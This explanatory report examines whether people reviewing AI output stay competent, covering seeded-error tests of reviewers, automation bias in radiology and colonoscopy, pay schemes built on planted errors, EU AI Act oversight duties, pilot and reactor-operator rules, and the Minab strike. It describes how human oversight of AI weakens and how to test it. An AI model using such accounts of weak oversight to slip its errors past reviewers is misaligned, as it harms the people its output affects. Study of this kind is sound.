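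Gan and Gan propose testing human reviewers on seeded errors both with and without the automated check. The difference in d'² between the two conditions measures what the check adds. Scoring the check alone on the same cases shows what it could add, and repeating that test on new work can reveal that the check has stopped working well.

With 100 flawed cases, raising the number of clean cases from 100 to 400 reduces the standard error of d' from about 0.25 to 0.16. This is because most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases when there are few false alarms. Either test would show whether reviewers are close to a 90% requirement, but a gradual decline is much harder to detect. In the intermediate organisation, expertise falls by 0.37 in one period without practice, but the smaller test measures d'² only to within about 0.8. By a rough calculation, detecting that fall reliably would take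 more than 7,000 flawed and 7,000 clean cases in each of two tests. After five periods without practice, about 540 of each would be enough to detect the total fall. Pooling results from several reviewers would also help.

Testers cannot plant an adenoma in a patient's bowel, so a test for endoscopists would have to use recorded video. That would measure whether they recognise an adenoma on screen, but not whether they move the camera carefully enough to bring it into view.

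Seeded errors could also help settle what the Polish study left open. Gan and Gan suggest introducing an automated check to different teams at different times, in random order, and testing everyone without its help throughout the rollout. Teams still waiting for the check would show how performance changes for other reasons. If some teams were also randomly assigned extra training, the researchers could find out whether it prevents a decline.

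### When skill and the automated check don't simply add up

The model assumes that the reviewer and the automated check provide independent evidence and that the reviewer uses both well. The mammography experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues roughly tests this. Under those assumptions, the radiologists, with a d' of 1.3 on their own and an AI system with a d' of 2.2, would have reached √(1.3² + 2.2²), or about 2.6. They reached 1.8, gaining less than a third of the d'² that the system could have added.

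One reason may be that radiologists and AI systems notice many of the same things. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a large study by Alex Moehring and others in which radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its view as separate confirmation when both were looking at the same features of the image. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls the second mistake correlation neglect.

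When reviewers use so little of what an automated check offers, their skill matters more than the model predicts, even while the check is working. Measuring how much reviewers use the check would give an organisation a stronger reason to keep them in practice. If it looked only at the check's accuracy, it might let their skill decline too soon.

Colonoscopy studies disagree about whether AI replaces skill or depends on it. If AI replaces skill, the least skilled endoscopists should gain most. They did in the Norwegian trial, and the randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* also found a benefit for junior endoscopists. But in *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, endoscopists with low adenoma detection rates barely improved with AI, from 19.3%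 to 20.0%, while those with high rates improved from 39.2% to 45.8%. Each group had only two endoscopists, and the larger gain could be chance. Trainees in the same study improved from 27.2% to 51.5%.

These results are compatible if bringing growths into the camera's view and recognising them are separate skills. The software can replace some of the skill of recognition, but it can mark only what the camera shows. It therefore helps a trainee who examines the bowel carefully but overlooks growths on the screen, and does little for a veteran who hurries past the folds that conceal them. If the skills are separate, recognition is the one most likely to fade with AI, while careful use of the camera becomes more valuable.

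The model has an exception when reviewers must keep false alarms very rare, because expertise can then help more with an automated check than without one. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and the same baseline, expertise worth 2 units of d'² raises the share of errors caught by 17 points without an automated check and by 19 points with one that adds another 2 units. Evidence from expertise or the check alone is often too weak to justify rejecting a finding, but the combined evidence reaches the threshold more often. Gan and Gan calculate that the exception can't occur once the automated check catches at least half of the errors without help from expertise, so it applies mainly to weak checks.

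### Paying reviewers to keep looking

A skilled reviewer still has to make the effort to check the AI's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what it costs to motivate that effort when an AI system rarely makes mistakes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their result, the "human-AI contracting paradox", in which motivating people to check an AI becomes more expensive as the AI improves. A firm may then do better by accepting some AI errors, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

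Suppose a firm pays reviewers a bonus for every finding that turns out to be right after their review, and careful checking takes effort that a reviewer values at $1. The check affects the bonus only if the AI was wrong, so it is worth the effort only when

AI's error rate × bonus ≥ $1

The bonus must be at least $20 if 5% of the AI's findings are wrong, and $200 if 0.5% are wrong. The firm pays it for nearly every finding, including all those that needed no correction. At the 0.5% error rate, the firm would pay almost $200,000 in bonuses on 1,000 findings to motivate $1,000 worth of effort.

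More complicated bonuses don't solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are right, the pay needed grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The result also covers schemes that check a random sample of answers or compare reviewers with one another.

Their remedy is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 5% of findings contain a planted error, a $20 bonus for each one caught makes careful checking worth an average of $1 per finding to the reviewer, however good the AI is. For 1,000 findings, the firm pays about $1,000 in bonuses, plus the cost of making the errors. The planted errors have to look like the AI's own mistakes, because a reviewer who can spot them at a glance has no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing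 real mistakes that reviewers have already corrected.

A firm could also pay only when a reviewer corrects a real AI error, as in a bug bounty. Their proof doesn't rule this out. With an error rate of 0.5%, the reward would also have to be $200, but the firm would pay it for only one finding in 200. This scheme requires a reliable way to confirm corrections, and reviewers willing to go a long time without being paid.

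These studies didn't test any of this on real reviewers. Yin and colleagues used real survey and protein data but calculated the reviewers' effort from a formula. The theory also assumes that people check only for money, while a doctor may check because a patient could be harmed. Wharton warns that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible, since radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. But the radiologists may be trying as hard as ever. If so, a bonus would do little, though planted errors might still help by making errors more common.

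Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that AI systems are cheaper to oversee when people can tell where the systems are likely to fail. Suppose 1,000 findings contain five errors, and all five are among 50 findings of a kind the reviewer knows to be risky. The error rate among those 50 is 10%, so a bonus of $10 on each is enough, and the firm pays at most $500. Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output.

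## Rules on who may check and how competent they must be

A bonus can give reviewers a reason to look carefully, but the firm can still choose who reviews. Some laws restrict that choice. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to assign competent people to oversee certain AI systems, but it doesn't define competence or explain how to measure it. US rules require reactor operators and airline pilots to have a set amount of recent practice and to pass periodic tests. These rules cover people who run machines, not people who review AI-generated analysis, but they address the same risk of losing skill through lack of practice.

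### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

The Act's human oversight duties cover "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who can get a loan. Others are part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, which would usually include software that reads mammograms. Mathematical proofs, reports of software flaws and consultants' reports generally fall outside both annexes, so these duties don't affect who reviews them.

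The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness may not help much. The doctors in Pakistan were misled by wrong advice despite their AI training, as were the consultants who received guidance on GPT-4. A provider might try to meet this duty with a warning in the manual, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether the warning helps reviewers catch more errors.

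The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% will get past both. But people tend to find the same faces hard to tell apart. Suppose 30% of false matches are such close lookalikes that neither person would notice, and each person catches six in seven of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but about 31% get past both, so the second person adds much less.

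The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, and their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

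### What applies in December 2026

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed both without rewording them.

| Duty | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in a weaker form |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
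| Articles 14 and 26, for products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As reasons for the postponement, the regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. This is a reasonable case for delaying design requirements that depend on the standards. It is less convincing for Article 26, because a hospital or bank could start training and testing its reviewers before the standards are ready.

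The AI literacy duty does not guarantee that a checker is competent. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. Knowing how AI works is also different from knowing the subject. A recruiter could understand language models well and still be unable to tell which engineer is better qualified.

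Even after the new dates, the Act will apply to systems that were already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a hiring system in November 2027, and employers could keep using the same design for years without the duties in Article 26. Frequent updates may bring many AI systems under the rules sooner, depending on which changes regulators consider significant.

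The regulation also moves AI in machinery to separate legislation. The Commission must carry over the relevant requirements of the section containing Article 14, but Article 26 is not among the provisions listed. Machine makers would then have to make oversight possible, but any duty to assign a competent overseer would have to come from other law.

### What "competence" leaves open

Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise oversight as they choose. It doesn't specify whether an overseer must be able to do the work without AI, how many errors they should catch, or how long they should have for each decision. Gan and Gan add that the Act doesn't specify how overseers keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that competence for periods when an automated component is unavailable. An overseer could be qualified when appointed and lose the relevant skill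 over the next two years.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but it is very weak evidence that those people can recognise a mistake.

Lawmakers could have left the measure of competence open but still required each deployer to choose one and record the results. The same words in the Act have to cover a teacher checking exam marks and a specialist checking a medical device, so no single test or number of hours would suit both. A bad measure could also be worse than none. A requirement of five years' experience, for example, would have relied on something that did not predict who found mistakes in decompiled code.

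Some of this may still come through guidance, since the July regulation requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26. Deployers will also have to keep their systems' automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs include reviewers' decisions, an organisation could see how often each reviewer overrules the system. When a reviewer has approved 10,000 findings in a row, the system may be very good or the reviewer may not be reading them. The organisation could find out which by planting errors and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

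### Shifts, tests and supervised returns

US rules for nuclear reactors are much more specific. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 55*, as it stood in July 2026, a reactor operator needs a licence, which requires a written exam and an operating test. To keep working, an operator at a power plant must complete at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, roughly a tenth of full-time hours. The operator must hold a required position on the crew and be responsible for its duties during those shifts, so watching a colleague doesn't count.

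An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under the direction of a qualified operator before returning. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift. The plant must also certify that the returning operator's qualifications are current.

All operators take an operating test every year and a written exam in each requalification programme, which lasts at most two years. In the standard programme, operators practise each year for events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years, they also practise for the failure of an automatic control system that affects the reactor's power. They can practise for these events on a simulator. The regulator may approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of the job.

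Each licence covers a particular facility, and operators have to keep up with changes to its design. An equivalent rule for AI would qualify a reviewer to check a particular system and require more training when a new version makes different kinds of mistake. Because models change every few months, reviewers could need a lot of training.

The rule for airline pilots is simpler. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires them to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, in the type of aircraft they will fly or an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the requirement must make three more under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing in the poorest visibility the airline may fly in. The check pilot can ask for additional manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

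| Requirement | Overseers under Article 26 | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Not specified | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days |
| Test of skill | Not specified | Operating test every year | Proficiency checks under other rules |
| Return after a lapse | Not specified | 40 supervised hours | Three supervised take-offs and landings |

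These minimums are easier to enforce than "competence", but meeting them doesn't prove that someone is good enough. The rules give no evidence that seven shifts preserve an operator's skill while six would not. Gan and Gan would start from how many errors people must catch unaided, then calculate how much skill they need in reserve to keep doing so until retraining takes effect.

### Counting landings without counting hand-flying

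A regulator can also count the wrong thing. The pilot rule requires a number of landings but doesn't specify how much of each the pilot must fly by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had done so, and was "not well positioned" to know how often pilots flew manually.

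FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide data confirmed the estimate. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used autopilot. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

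Pilots' accounts of how often they flew by hand were a poor guide to their skill. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they had to fly with only basic instruments, their average scores for different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard.

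Official tests did not necessarily reveal the problem, because they allowed some automation. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid errors. Similarly, a reviewer who uses their usual AI assistant during a competence test could hide a lack of skill.

The audit's findings on monitoring are even more relevant to AI, because a pilot watching an autopilot does something close to review. An older study found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. Yet only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors examined specifically mentioned monitoring by pilots. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the standard phrases pilots say aloud. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots notice changes to the autopilot's settings or departures from the flight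 path, which is much like seeding errors to test a reviewer.

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA define such measures. The FAA agreed to describe pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. It also argued that a new rule, which included more training in manual flying, already met the office's other recommendation, to set standards for practice. The auditors considered both recommendations unresolved in January 2016.

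A basic test for people who review AI could be short. Suppose an organisation plants 20 errors and requires reviewers to catch at least 14. Someone who catches 80% of errors on average will pass about 91% of the time, and someone who catches 50% will pass about 6%. The test would also need a limit on false alarms.

It is harder to write a competence test for checkers where nobody can establish the right answers. A simulator can show whether an operator kept the reactor cool, but an employer ranking job applicants never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Regulators could reasonably require tests for reading scans long before they could write a fair test for hiring.

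### Evidence from a machine without an expert

Courts usually hear technical analysis from an expert witness, whom the other side can question. Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover cases where a party instead offers an AI system's output directly, such as an estimate of a car's speed from a video. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the proposal for comment in August 2025.

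The rule would hold the output to the standard that Rule 702 already sets for experts. The party offering the output would have to show that, more likely than not, the output would help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

The Department of Justice opposed the proposal, and critics argued that judges could already exclude unreliable machine evidence under existing rules. Another objection is that the rule might encourage parties to leave out the expert, because it would describe how to get the evidence admitted without one. The committee wrote in its note on the rule that it does not intend this, but parties may do so anyway to save the expert's fee. Lawyers could also disagree about which instruments count as simple.

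Rule 707 would test the reliability of the software but not the competence of the person checking it. A judge with no training in video analysis would have to decide whether the software was reliable, possibly without an expert from either side. A published error rate would help, but a system that is right 95% of the time could still be wrong about the particular car in a video. The party opposing the evidence might have to hire an expert to find out, which would shift the cost of checking to that party.

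The comment period closed in February 2026, and the rule is not in force. On the normal timetable, a proposal published in August 2025 could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and only if the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approve it.

### Human approval and the strike on Minab

In February 2026 a strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

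Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, but that a human makes the final decision. A requirement for human approval would therefore have changed little. The AI Act's duties would not have applied, because the Act excludes military systems.

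The number of targets isn't enough to tell how carefully anyone checked them. A thousand in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people could have worked in parallel. Five reviewers on duty throughout would have had about seven minutes per target, and 40 nearly an hour. Planners might also have approved some targets weeks earlier, with more time to check them but older information.

The reported causes would also need different remedies. If reviewers had only outdated images, even a very skilled reviewer could have approved the school as a target, and the military would need a rule on how recent the evidence must be. If they had newer images or a warning and didn't check them, they may have lacked time or trusted the system too much. If they checked and misunderstood the evidence, better training might have helped.

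The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders don't know how many people reviewed this target, how long they spent on it, or what training they had. They also don't know whether the military had ever measured how often its reviewers caught a wrong target.
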